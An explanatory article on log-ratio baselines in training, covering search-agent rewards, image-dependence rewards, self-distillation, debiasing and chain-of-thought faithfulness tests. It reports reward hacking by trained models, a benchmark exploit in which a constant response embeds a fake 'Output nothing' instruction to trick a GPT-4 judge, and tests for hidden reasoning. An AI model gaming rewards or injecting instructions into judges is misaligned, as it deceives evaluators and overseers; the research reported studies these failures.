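A reward for correct answers is the same whether a model read the evidence or guessed from habit, so training can strengthen the guessing. Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There* describes this happening with medical images. Researchers rewarded Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, for correctly answering questions about scans and slides. The trained model reached 58.8% accuracy across four benchmarks, the highest of the three versions they compared. When they swapped each image for an unrelated one, the untrained model changed its answer 48.2% of the time and the trained model 39.8%. The same answer can be right for both images, but that was equally true before training.

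A third version, trained only on medical text, did worse when given the right image. On questions about microscope slides, it scored 56% with the correct slides and 65% with the wrong ones.

Training can add a reward for what the evidence contributed, such as the rise in the correct answer's probability. When a model is rewarded for its reasoning, a no-reasoning baseline often cancels out because every response to a question shares it. Search agents retrieve different documents in different responses, so a baseline can vary between responses and affect what the model learns.

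### Rewards for each search

A search agent reasons, sends a query, reads the results and repeats until it answers. If only the final answer earns a reward, a search that found the key document gets the same credit as one that found nothing. If every response to a question fails, the group-relative advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

IGPO (information gain-based policy optimization) rewards each search for the rise in the reference answer's probability. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization*, found that during IGPO training, attempts that ended in a correct answer had built up much larger gains than those that failed. Their method uses the gain to decide which unfinished attempts to continue. The agent is rewarded for the gain itself only when an attempt is cut short, so it has less reason to inflate the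 gain. The method's average accuracy on seven question-answering tests was 2.9% higher than the best alternative's with a 3-billion-parameter model and 1.8% higher with a 7-billion-parameter one.

Dou (2026), in *CIGPO*, applies the reward to an agent that chooses which documents to read from a fixed set. The reward for reading document t is

log p(reference answer | question, documents 1 to t) − log p(reference answer | question, documents 1 to t − 1)

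A frozen copy of the model computes both terms. Dou trained a 3-billion-parameter model with the extra reward on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. After 50 steps, its answers had an F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the reference) of 0.429, compared with 0.430 for a model rewarded only for its final answer. By step 150, all of the second model's outputs broke the required format and earned the same penalty, so there were no differences in reward left to learn from. The model with the extra reward kept improving, to 0.518 at step 200.

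Dou attributes the result to the variation that the extra reward kept within each group. Each group contained only two responses, which makes identical rewards more likely, and any other reward that varied might have worked too. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the log-ratio measures a document's value well.

Gao and Marttinen (2026), in *MAVEN*, let a model edit a memory of passages from a long text. It can add a passage, drop one, or explain how two fit together. The value of the memory is the share of the answer's loss that it removes:

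value = (loss without evidence − loss with the memory) / loss without evidence

The loss is the average negative log-probability of the reference answer's tokens. If the memory lowers it from 2.0 to 0.5, the value is (2.0 − 0.5) / 2.0 = 0.75. Dividing by the initial loss puts easy and hard questions on one scale, but the group-relative advantage largely cancels both this division and RLPR's division by answer length.

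When the model adds or drops a passage, its reward is the resulting change in value, so it gains by removing a misleading passage. Some passages are useless until the model finds a second one, so the model also gets credit for each passage still in memory at the end, based on how much the final value would fall without it. On LongBench v2, a test of reasoning over long texts, three models trained this way scored 3.2 to 4.0 points higher than when trained with the best alternative, which rewarded finding passages already known to be relevant.

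### Potential-based shaping

Extra rewards for intermediate steps can teach a model to collect those rewards instead of completing the task. In a 1999 study of this problem, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell cited a program that learned to ride a simulated bicycle in circles because it was rewarded for moving towards its goal and was not penalised for moving away.

Potential-based shaping avoids this by making each extra reward the change in a single quantity, the potential Φ, which depends only on the current state. For a step from state s to state s′, the extra reward is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the intermediate values cancel:

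(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φₙ − Φₙ₋₁) = Φₙ − Φ₀

A model that goes in a circle earns no extra reward overall, because it ends where it began. If the potential also has the same value, usually zero, wherever a task can end, the extra rewards add up to the same total for every attempt from the same start. They then leave the best policy unchanged, although they may help the model find it sooner.

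The search rewards don't meet that last condition, because the final potential depends on which documents the agent found. Suppose one strategy answers correctly 80% of the time and ends with an average potential of −3, while another answers correctly 75% of the time and ends at −1. If the potential counts for a tenth as much as a correct answer, the totals are 0.50 and 0.65, leaving out the shared starting value, so training favours the less accurate strategy. Subtracting the final potential when the agent answers would remove this effect. But developers who prefer documented answers to lucky guesses may want the reward to change which strategy is best.

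Clipping can also break the cancellation. *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* gives an example with three searches, in which the potential is the average log-probability of the reference answer's tokens:

| | Start | Search 1 | Search 2 | Search 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential | −8 | −4 | −7 | −7 |
| Change | – | +4 | −3 | 0 |
| Change, clipped to ±2 | – | +2 | −2 | 0 |

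The changes add up to +1, the true improvement, but the clipped changes add up to 0. Clipping can also produce a positive reward when the potential ends where it started. For example, a fall of 4 followed by two rises of 2 would earn +2.

### Leaving out the agent's own text

The potential in that example comes from a prompt that contains only the question and the retrieved documents, so the agent can't raise it by hinting at answers in its reasoning. Rewording a thought or a query doesn't change the potential unless it leads to different documents.

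The method, called ECA, credits each search with the total change in potential from just before it to the end, so a search can earn credit for what it led to. For example, one test question asks where the country with a certain ISO code is. The first search identifies the country as Cabo Verde, which may not make the answer "central Atlantic Ocean" much more probable, but it makes the successful second search possible. The potential before the first search is the same in every response, so it cancels when responses are compared, but the potential before a later search depends on what the agent had already found and doesn't cancel. A search that returns only familiar documents gets no positive extra credit.

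*Evidence-Based Credit Assignment* reports higher average accuracy over seven tests than training on final answers alone, with a rise from 37.2% to 38.2% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 37.8% to 42.6% for a 7-billion-parameter one. The smaller model also sent a duplicate query in only 25% of its searches for an answer, down from 42%.

The extra reward gave the smaller model something to learn from in 98% of the groups in which every response had failed. When the researchers applied the credit only to the words of the query, and not to the reasoning before it, just as many failed groups had a signal, but accuracy fell to 35.3%. So it matters which tokens get the credit, as well as whether rewards vary.

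The experiments don't include a version with the agent's text in the scoring prompt, so they don't show how much of the gain came from leaving it out. The restricted prompt also leaves a loophole, because a document that mentions the answer in passing can make that answer more probable without supporting it.

### Maximising the difference an image makes

For images, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, began by examining 200 mistakes that a model made after training with GRPO. They attributed 67% of them to misreading the image. Their method, PAPO, runs the model on each response twice, once with the full image and once with a random 60% of it masked. It then trains the model to increase the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two runs, which is the average log-ratio over the responses the model writes:

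average of [log p(response | question, full image) − log p(response | question, masked image)]

PAPO adds this term directly to the training objective, so subtracting the group's mean reward doesn't cancel it. Average accuracy rose from 47.9% to 49.9% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 58.8% to 61.7% for a 7-billion-parameter one. About 60% of the 7-billion-parameter model's gain came from a single counting test. The paper's highest average relative gains, 17.5% over all the tests and 19.1% on those that depend most on the image, come from a comparison with a model whose training had collapsed.

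The divergence has no upper limit, and a model can increase it without getting better at interpreting images. Suppose the model gives a token a probability of 0.5 with the full image. If training lowers the token's probability with the masked image from 0.05 to 0.0005, the log-ratio rises from 2.3 to 6.9, but the model's output for the full image stays the same.

The formula printed in the paper gives an even stronger incentive. It estimates the divergence as r − log r − 1, where r is the token's probability with the full image divided by its probability with the masked image. In the example, this estimate rises from 6.7 to 992. It is also positive when r is below 1, so it can reward a token that the full image made less probable.

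Wang and colleagues saw the effects when they gave the term more weight. The smaller model did best at a weight of 0.02. At 0.04, its training collapsed and its average accuracy fell to 34.4%, compared with 47.9% without the term. The larger model's training collapsed at 0.02, and its reasoning included words unrelated to the problem. Such words can increase the divergence just as relevant ones can, as long as the model writes them only when it sees the full image.

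Masking the whole image made training collapse sooner. A blank image also teaches the model to respond to the presence of an image, regardless of what it shows. As training collapsed, the model's output became more random both with and without the mask. Penalising randomness in both cases prevented the collapse at 0.02 but not at 0.04.

### Hiding the relevant region

Masking patches at random shows whether an answer depends on the image, but not whether it depends on the right part. *Evidence-RL* (2026) hides a region that probably contains the evidence, such as the object in question, and compares the effect with that of hiding other regions of the same size. It hides a region by replacing the model's internal representation of it with the average of its surroundings. The sensitivity s of an answer to a region is

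s(region) = log p(answer | full image) − log p(answer | image with the region hidden)

and the margin is

margin = tanh[(s(evidence region) − mean s(other regions)) / standard deviation of s(other regions)]

The full-image term appears in every sensitivity, so it cancels in the subtraction. The margin therefore compares one damaged image with others, which removes any effect of hiding a region that doesn't depend on what the region shows. If hiding the evidence lowers the answer's log-probability by 2.0, and hiding other regions lowers it by 0.4 on average with a standard deviation of 0.8, the margin is tanh(2), or 0.96. Tanh keeps the margin between −1 and 1, so the model can't increase it without limit as it can with PAPO.

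The reward multiplies the correctness score by a factor that rises with the margin, then adds a tenth of the margin. A completely wrong answer can earn at most 0.1. In one example, two responses gave the same correct count, but the first earned 0.78 and the second earned 0.11 because the second answer hardly depended on the relevant object.

The method requires the approximate location of the evidence, which the researchers took from existing labels of objects in the training images. When they used the location of a random object instead, the average margin fell from 0.268 to 0.015, so the margin depends on what the hidden region contains.

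*Evidence-RL* compares the reward with others on Qwen3.5-9B, using the same training data:

| Training | Average over nine tests, % |
|---|---|
| None | 62.5 |
| Correct answers only | 61.2 |
| PAPO | 41.1 |
| Correct answers and region margin | 73.8 |

PAPO's score is low because the model fell into repetitive loops, and 58% of its responses used up the limit of 24,000 tokens. The lead over training on correct answers alone probably overstates what the margin adds, because that training seems to have damaged much more than the model's use of images. It cut the score on MMMU, a test of university subjects, from 66.2% to 36.0%. The region margin improved on the untrained model for all four models that the researchers tried, by between 1.3 and 11.3 points on average.

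The model could still game the margin after it was bounded. In a version that averaged the margin over all the reasoning tokens instead of scoring the final answer, the model raised its average by leaving out words that didn't depend on the image. Its reasoning on counting questions shrank to 3.6 tokens. This version earned higher rewards in training, but its average gain on the tests was slightly smaller, 10.6 points instead of 11.3.

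The trained model also became less likely to answer from general knowledge. One test question, shown with a blank image, is about the mass of a cement truck and offers 20 tons, 20 pounds and 20 ounces. The original model chose 20 tons. The trained model replied that it couldn't tell from the image, which would be sensible for a question about the picture, but common knowledge was enough to answer this one. Average accuracy on eight tests without images fell by only 0.27 points, so the model hadn't lost the knowledge.

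A good measure of visual evidence doesn't always make a good training signal. *Look Where It Counts* (Tiwari, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared an answer's log-probability when the model also saw a close-up of the relevant region with that when it saw an irrelevant close-up. On questions about small details, this log-ratio separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98, where guessing gives 0.5. But when the log-ratio was used to decide which responses a model should learn from, accuracy was 70.7%, compared with 71.2% when the model learned equally from all of them and 71.7% before training. Applying it to individual tokens gave 69.1%. The training was short and the differences are small, but neither use of the log-ratio improved accuracy.

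### Using the difference only to weight credit

A safer design chooses whether to encourage a response based on whether its answer is correct, and uses the comparison only to divide the credit among its tokens. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens See Equally*, measure the divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the image. They take the logarithm of one plus this value, so that a few extreme tokens don't dominate, and rescale the results to between 0 and 1 within each response. Tokens above 0.4 get extra weight, and those below get less. They then rescale the weights to keep their average at one.

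The comparison can't turn a wrong answer into a rewarded one, because the weights are never negative and don't change the total credit. The model also gains nothing directly by widening the divergence. Ye and colleagues report higher accuracy than with PAPO on tests of maths, logic and other subjects. But the weights are relative, so even if a response barely uses the image, its most image-dependent token gets the full extra weight.

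### Hints that only one copy of the model sees

The evidence can also be a hint that the model won't have when people use it. In on-policy self-distillation, a model attempts a problem without help. A second copy reads the same attempt with the solution in its prompt and gives its own probabilities for each next token. Training then moves the first copy's probabilities towards the second's. This gives the model feedback on every token without a larger model as a teacher. For token t, the log-ratio is

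log p(token t | problem, solution, earlier tokens) − log p(token t | problem, earlier tokens)

The score is positive if the solution made the token more probable. A copy that knows the answer is 12 may write "12" at once, and the copy without the solution can match this only by guessing or by memorising the answer. *EDGE-OPD* (Lazaridis, Bates and colleagues, 2026) explains that some of the gap between the copies can't be closed, because it depends on information that only one of them has. Trying to close it anyway trains the model to act as if it had seen the solution. In principle a maths problem determines its solution, so what the model lacks is usable information, in the sense that Xu and colleagues defined.

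RLSD (reinforcement learning with self-distillation), which Lazaridis and colleagues describe, doesn't try to match the informed copy. An automatic check decides whether the response was right, and the log-ratio e adjusts the credit for each token:

credit = A × clip(exp(sign(A) × e), 1 − ε, 1 + ε)

A is the group-relative advantage, and ε limits how far the multiplier can move from one. Tokens that the solution made more probable get more credit in a successful response, and tokens that it made less probable get more blame in a failed one. The multiplier stays positive as long as ε is below one, so the hint never changes whether training encourages or discourages a response.

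EDGE-OPD has no such check. It uses the log-ratio to choose tokens, and moves the model towards the informed copy only where the hint made the token more probable. Lazaridis and colleagues tested it by training a 4-billion-parameter model to call itself "EdgeRunner AI" without a prompt that gave it this name. Ordinary self-distillation failed completely because the model never wrote the name, so there was nothing to reinforce. They then included the prompt while the model wrote half of the training responses. Ordinary self-distillation now taught the model to give the name in up to 67% of answers to questions about its identity, compared with up to 58% for EDGE-OPD. Scores on a maths competition differed too little to separate the methods. The improvement therefore came from including the prompt during sampling, and selecting tokens by log-ratio added no clear benefit.

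### Lost hesitation

*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews what happens when models learn maths from copies of themselves that are given the solution. It reports that Kaur and colleagues found relative losses of up to 17% in models already trained to reason at length, although the same hints helped models trained only to follow instructions. A copy given the solution is less likely to write "wait" or "maybe", so the log-ratio for such words is negative and training makes them rarer. But a model without the solution needs to hesitate and try other approaches.

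The average score can hide this damage. In another experiment in the review, self-distillation raised the share of problems that Qwen3-8B solved in a single attempt from 71.9% to 73.4%. But the share it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%, because the model had lost some of its less common ways to reach an answer. Changing the hint can help. In a further study, using a critique that kept the correct steps of the model's own attempt and rewrote only the wrong ones led to a score 5.3 points higher than using the full solution.

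The log-ratio may not reflect the hint's content. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (He, Wu and Wang, 2026) scored each token in 400 attempts at maths problems under two opposite hints. One hint described the solution as correct and praised its reasoning, and the other described it as wrong and condemned it. Between 8% and 10% of tokens shifted noticeably under both hints, and over 91% of those shifted in the same direction. The largest shifts were mostly in words such as "Wait", "Therefore" and "But", while numbers and mathematical symbols hardly shifted. The researchers repeated the test with correct and incorrect solutions as the hints and reached the same conclusions.

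Much of the log-ratio therefore measures the effect of having any hint in the prompt. Deleting a document causes a similar problem because it also changes the kind of task. Comparing the two hints with each other would remove the shift they share, as the matched regions do for images. He and colleagues chose a simpler correction, which gives less credit to tokens that shift a lot under either hint, while the answer check still determines the direction of training. RLSD would give some of those tokens more credit. The correction consistently beat GRPO on maths tests.

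## Can a classifier or reward model be trained not to rely on part of its input?

A baseline can also shape what a model learns from labelled examples. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the training examples often wrote contradictions by negating the premise, so the word "not" became a clue to the label. A model that learns this clue does well on similar examples but fails on those where "not" doesn't indicate a contradiction.

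In 2019, several research groups proposed almost the same remedy. They trained a weak model on the clue alone, then trained the main model to predict only what the weak one could not. The method worked on tests designed so that the clue would not help, but it usually lowered accuracy somewhat on ordinary tests. Newer work applies related ideas to reward models, which can learn to ignore the prompt when scoring a response.

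### Training alongside a partial-input model

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, begin with a partial-input model, which might see only the hypothesis, or only simple features such as how many words the sentences share. They then freeze it and train the main model on the full input. During training, the two models make a joint prediction:

combined probability of a label ∝ p_main(label | full input) × p_partial(label | part of the input)

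The symbol ∝ means the products are rescaled to add up to one. The training loss depends on the combined probability, but only the main model's parameters change. After training, the main model is used alone.

Suppose there are two labels and the main model gives each 0.5. With the usual loss, the gradient on the right label's score, which sets how strongly an example changes the model, is one minus the probability of the right label. Training the main model alone would give 0.5 for every example. In the joint prediction, the gradient depends on the partial-input model:

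| Partial-input model's probability for the right label | Combined probability | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The main model therefore learns least from examples where the shortcut gives the right label, and most from those where it gives the wrong one. If the shortcut is right 90% of the time, the average push towards its label is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so training does not push the main model to learn the shortcut. Without the partial-input model, the average push would be 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4.

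He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, reached the same formula by having the main model fit whatever the partial-input model leaves unexplained. They showed that the main model learns nothing from an example if the partial-input model is certain of the right label, and trains as usual if the partial-input model gives every label the same probability.

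If the combined prediction fits the data perfectly, the main model's probabilities are proportional to p(label | full input) / p(label | part of the input). Used alone, the main model then ranks labels by the log-ratio at full subtraction strength, in a single run with no baseline.

It also has the log-ratio's weakness, because it discounts everything the partial input predicts, including what is true. He and colleagues point out that an unordered list of a sentence's words narrows down its meaning without determining it, so a model that predicts well from the list isn't relying only on accidents of the dataset. They think the problem is the relation between a feature and the label, which can change, rather than the feature itself.

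### Gains on shifted tests, losses on ordinary ones

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, measured both sides of the trade-off with BERT, a 2018 language model. They trained it on MNLI, a large inference dataset, using a partial-input model that saw only the hypothesis. The "hard" subset of the test set contains examples that such a model gets wrong. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

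| Training | Full test | Hard subset |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6 | 76.8 |
| Product of the two models | 82.8 | 79.8 |
| Product with a learned weight | 79.5 | 79.2 |
| Confidence regularization | 84.1 | 78.3 |

The product gained 3.0 points on the hard subset and lost 1.8 on the full test. Since the full test includes the hard examples, accuracy on the rest must have fallen by more than 1.8 points.

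Utama and colleagues' confidence regularization lost less accuracy. It trains an ordinary model as a teacher, then trains a second model to match a softened version of the teacher's probabilities. The softening raises each probability to the power 1 − β, where β is the partial-input model's probability for the right label, and rescales the results to sum to 1. With two labels, a teacher's probability of 0.95 becomes 0.57 if β is 0.9, but falls only to 0.93 if β is 0.1. The second model learns to be less confident on examples where a shortcut is enough to find the right label, but the softening never changes which label the teacher ranks first.

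The learned weight in the table comes from Clark and colleagues, who found that the plain product can overcorrect. They added an artificial clue to inference examples, along with a second token that showed whether the clue was reliable. When it wasn't, the main model learned to cancel the partial-input model's expected mistake. Working alone, it then gave the clue's label an average probability of 22.5%, although an unbiased model would have given it about 33%. Their solution was to let the main model decide how far to trust the partial-input model on each example:

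combined score = log p_main + g × log p_partial

Here g is a non-negative weight that the main model computes from the input. Using g raised the average in the artificial test to 34.5%. But on real data, the main model sometimes set g near zero and learned the shortcut, so Clark and colleagues added a penalty to discourage this. With the penalty, a reading-comprehension model's F1 score on passages with a planted distracting sentence rose from 42.5 to 51.8, while its score on ordinary passages fell from 80.6 to 75.9. They chose the penalty's size using the test set, which probably makes the result look better than it is.

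In *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021) derived the weak model from the main model's early layers and trained both together. They report high accuracy on ordinary tests and competitive results on tests whose data distribution differs from the training data.

### The dispute over VQA-CP

For questions about images, the partial input is the question alone. *RUBi* (2019) adds a question-only branch to the model during training and reports accuracy 5.94 points above the previous best on VQA-CP, a dataset that rearranges an older one so that the usual answers differ between training and testing. For example, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in testing.

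On the same test, Clark and colleagues' plain product raised accuracy only from 39.2% to 39.9%. The learned weight raised it to 48.7%, and adding the penalty raised it to 52.1%.

Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, argued that such gains might be weak evidence that a model uses the image. The rearrangement had roughly reversed the answer frequencies, so a method could score better just by favouring answers that were rare in training. They showed this with a program that ignored the image and read only the first few words of the question. It identified the question type from those words and guessed at random, giving rarer training answers a higher chance. It got 83.3% of yes/no questions right, compared with 72.6% for Clark and colleagues' best version.

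A learned weight can produce this reversal. Suppose "yes" is right for 70% of one type of question in training, and the image doesn't help. To keep the combined prediction at 70%, the main model must give "yes" 50% if the weight is 1, but only 30% if the weight is 2. Clark and colleagues show training examples with weights as high as 5.96. Such a weight doesn't prove that the main model reversed the frequencies, because the particular question may just be easier to guess than its type suggests.

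Two common practices hid the problem. Many researchers used the test set to choose their settings, which favours settings that exploit the reversal. They also checked for losses on ordinary data by retraining the model on a more balanced dataset, where there was little to reverse. Teney and colleagues instead held out 8,000 of the VQA-CP training questions and tested a simple method that trains a model to give the right answer a low probability when the question comes with a random image. The setting with the highest overall test accuracy raised that accuracy from 38.8% to 55.4%, but lowered accuracy on the held-out questions from 64.7% to 54.2%.

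They recommended judging methods on questions whose answers aren't yes, no or a number, because guessing rarely works on them. With a milder setting, their method raised accuracy on these questions from 44.0% to 46.0% but lowered it on the held-out ones from 55.7% to 53.4%. This suggests a real but modest improvement, much smaller than the headline figures.

### Scores that ignore the prompt

A reward model scores a response to a prompt as an estimate of human preference. Developers use these scores to train language models. Each example in the reward model's training data consists of a prompt, a response that people chose and one that they rejected. The usual method models the probability of the human choice as σ(score of chosen − score of rejected), where σ converts any number into a probability and maps zero to 0.5.

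Most pairs of responses appear with only one prompt, so a reward model can fit the data without using the prompt, by learning which responses people tend to like. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, found signs of this in a strong reward model based on Llama 3. When they replaced the prompts with random others from its training data, the reward gaps between chosen and rejected responses stayed centred on their original values.

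Language models used as judges can fail more severely. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted a "null model" that gives the same response to every instruction. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a 2023 version of GPT-4 compares each response with a reference, the null model's length-adjusted win rate was 86.5%. It also scored 9.55 out of 10 on the MT-Bench benchmark.

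Constant responses that praised their own accuracy and clarity won less than 1% of the time. The successful response imitated the layout of the judge's own prompt and contained a fake instruction, "Output nothing", followed by two empty outputs. The judge compared those instead of the real responses, and the layout made its usual way of breaking such ties count as a win for the constant response. This alone had a win rate of 76.8%, and an opening string found by automated search raised it further. The exploit was therefore closer to hacking the judge than to appealing to its preferences. Replacing the real instruction with an unrelated one would have exposed it, since a response that wins regardless of the instruction can't be winning because it answers well.

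### Separating the prompt-free part

Mao and colleagues make this kind of replacement systematic. They split the score gap between two responses into a prompt-free part, which is the same for every prompt, and a prompt-related part, which is the remainder. To find the prompt-free part d, they compute the gap under the original prompt and under several others, then search for the value at which

average of σ(gap under each prompt − d) = 0.5

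Once d has been subtracted, neither response is preferred on average across the prompts. Take three prompts with equal weight:

| Gap, original prompt | Gaps, two other prompts | Prompt-free part | Prompt-related part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 and 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 and −3 | 0 | 3 |

The original gap is the same in both rows, but in the first the model would prefer the same response whatever the prompt.

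A plain average of scores can mislead because the training only compares responses to the same prompt, which doesn't put scores for different prompts on a common scale. Mao and colleagues give the example of a response that scores a million on 0.1% of prompts and zero on the rest, and another that scores zero on that 0.1% and one on the rest. The first has a much higher average, but the second is better on 99.9% of prompts. The function σ limits the influence of the extreme scores, and d is about −1, which favours the second.

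The split still depends on the weight given to each prompt. If all the weight goes to the original prompt, the whole gap counts as prompt-free. Mismatched prompts are also unusual inputs, so this baseline is uncertain in the same way as a blank image or an "N/A" review.

Mao and colleagues use the prompt-free part to decide the order of training, because they don't consider the prompt-related part accurate enough to use as a score. At each step, the reward model trains on pairs whose prompt-free gap is below a moving threshold. The other pairs go back to the pool for a limited number of later chances. A negative gap means people chose the response the model would usually rank lower. Starting with these pairs resembles the 2019 methods, which give larger gradients to examples where the shortcut misleads.

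One test used a dataset in which people had chosen the longer response in 80% of pairs. Reordering raised average accuracy from 50.6% to 55.8% on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model ranks the better of two responses first. On ordinary preference data, accuracy rose from 72% to 82% for a model based on Llama 3 8B and from 66% to 75% for one based on Mistral 7B. RRM, an earlier method that adds mismatched prompts and responses to the training data, reached 77% and 70%, respectively.

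These gains are large, but the comparison doesn't include a version that puts pairs with a small total gap first. Some of the benefit may come from concentrating on difficult pairs, whether or not the difficulty is related to the prompt.

### Recovering the prompt from the response

A response that addresses its prompt should contain clues to what the prompt was. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well the prompt can be predicted from the response. A small decoder takes a list of features extracted from the response and predicts the numerical representation that Llama 3 8B gives the prompt. The score is the squared error of that prediction, so lower is better. Like reordering dialogue replies by how well they predict the message, this method works from the response back to the prompt, as does the other side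 of the Bayes identity.

The decoder trained on 20,000 prompts with four responses each. The responses to each prompt differ in style and length, which encourages the decoder to rely on content. It gave a lower error to the original response than to a longer or more flattering rewrite in 87.7% of cases. It did no better than chance, at 48.7%, in distinguishing responses that people had chosen from those they had rejected. Its error measures whether a response is on topic, but is almost no help in judging whether the response is good.

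Lu and colleagues therefore add it to the usual training rather than replacing human preferences:

probability of the human choice = σ[score gap + k × (error of chosen − error of rejected)]

The constant k sets how strong the added term is. If the chosen response fits the prompt better, the term is negative and the reward model must learn a larger score gap to compensate. By contrast, a partial-input model that favours the right label leaves the main model less to learn.

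The method raised the RewardBench accuracy of a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B from 83.2% to 86.8%, compared with 85.9% for RRM. With the 2B version, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 74.5%, below RRM's 75.5%. Accuracy on the safety questions fell from 89.7% to 88.2% with the 9B model and from 83.2% to 79.1% with the 2B model. The right response to a harmful request is often a refusal, which reveals less about the request than a dangerous answer does. Lu and colleagues had already switched off the added term for the roughly 7% of training pairs where it most strongly opposed the human choice.

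### What a response may earn under any prompt

A large prompt-free gap between two responses' scores can be partly deserved, though Mao and colleagues describe it as prejudice. Suppose a clear response scores 3 points higher than a garbled one under every prompt. The prompt-free part of the gap is then 3 and the prompt-related part is 0, so a score based only on the prompt-related part would rate the two responses as equal. The same would happen with a polite response and an abusive one. A refusal is different, because its value depends on what the person asked.

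Reordering the training data carries less of this risk than subtracting the prompt-free part, because the final reward model can still give credit for clarity and harmlessness. In Mao and colleagues' test with Llama 3 8B, accuracy on safety questions rose from 67% to 81%.

Length is harder to classify. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) observes that people usually prefer more detailed and comprehensive responses, which also tend to be longer. Penalising length may therefore penalise detail too, but leaving a reward model's preference for length uncorrected rewards padding.

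Some recent methods try to separate features by whether they should affect the score, instead of by whether they depend on the prompt. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model to keep information that predicts human preference and filter out the rest. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* divides the model's internal representation into two parts and bases the score on only one. The other is meant to hold attributes such as length and flattery, and training discourages it from carrying information about the reward. But if people in the training data usually chose longer responses, length predicts their preferences, and their choices alone don't show whether they preferred the length itself or the detail that came with it.

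Rewriting a response to change one feature at a time gives more direct evidence. Lu and colleagues had a model lengthen responses and then shorten them again without changing the content. The ordinary 9B reward model scored the shorter version higher only 24.6% of the time. The one trained with the prompt decoder did so 48.0% of the time, close to the 50% expected if length had no effect. Training with the prompt decoder also raised accuracy from 50.0% to 64.2% at choosing a long response that stayed on topic over one that drifted.

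## Would the model have given the same answer without its written reasoning?

Developers read chains of thought to check why a model gave an answer or took an action. But a chain of thought can look sound even if the answer was determined before the model wrote any reasoning. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, point out that reading the reasoning is informative only if it shapes the answer. To test whether it does, researchers remove or alter the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. Some training rewards use the same comparison.

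Three claims about a piece of reasoning are easy to confuse. The reasoning was needed if the model would have answered differently without it. It was used if changing the text would have changed the answer. It gives the true causes if it includes whatever led the model to the answer. A model that can add 27 and 45 in one step may still copy its answer from a written sum, and so use reasoning it didn't need. Another model may need several lines of algebra to reach an answer, but those lines may omit the hint in the prompt that led it to choose that method.

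### Four changes to the reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested an Anthropic assistant with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Its chains of thought averaged four sentences. The researchers changed them in four ways:

| Test | Change | Comparison | What no difference suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
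| Early answering | Cut the reasoning off at some point, or remove it all | Final answers | The missing part wasn't needed |
| Adding mistakes | Put a mistake in one sentence and let the model continue | Final answers | The model ignored the mistake or recovered from it |
| Filler | Replace the reasoning with dots | Accuracy with more or fewer dots | Extra processing alone doesn't explain the benefit of reasoning |
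| Paraphrasing | Reword the beginning and let the model continue | Accuracy | The benefit doesn't depend on the exact wording |

When a test cuts the reasoning short or adds a mistake to it, an unchanged answer suggests that the model didn't rely on the reasoning. The filler and paraphrasing tests look for hidden reasoning, so unchanged accuracy in those tests counts in favour of the written reasoning. While writing, a model might do calculations that don't appear in the text, or encode information in its choice of words. Lanham and colleagues found no sign of either. Adding dots didn't improve accuracy, and paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original.

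Results on the other tests varied widely by subject. The reasoning changed more than 60% of answers on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but fewer than 10% on three sets of school science questions. Adding a mistake to the reasoning changed about 52% of answers on AQuA and 7% on ARC Easy, the easiest science set, averaged over where the mistake occurred. In one AQuA problem, 30% of people own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model had correctly multiplied the two to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it calculated 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%.

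Reasoning can change answers without improving them. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, but cutting it short changed more answers than on any other question set except AQuA.

Counting changed answers is also cruder than measuring the log-ratio. Reasoning that raises an answer's probability from 0.51 to 0.99 has a log-ratio of 0.66 but doesn't change the model's choice. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), which applies all four tests to reasoning in different languages, reports changes in log-probability as well.

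### Easy questions

An unchanged answer may mean only that the question was easy. On ARC Easy, Lanham and colleagues' model was right 96% of the time both with and without reasoning. It was wrong on only 4% of the questions each time, so reasoning could have changed at most 8% of its answers, however closely the model followed it. On AQuA, accuracy was 28% without reasoning and 43% with it, so at least 15% of the answers must have changed.

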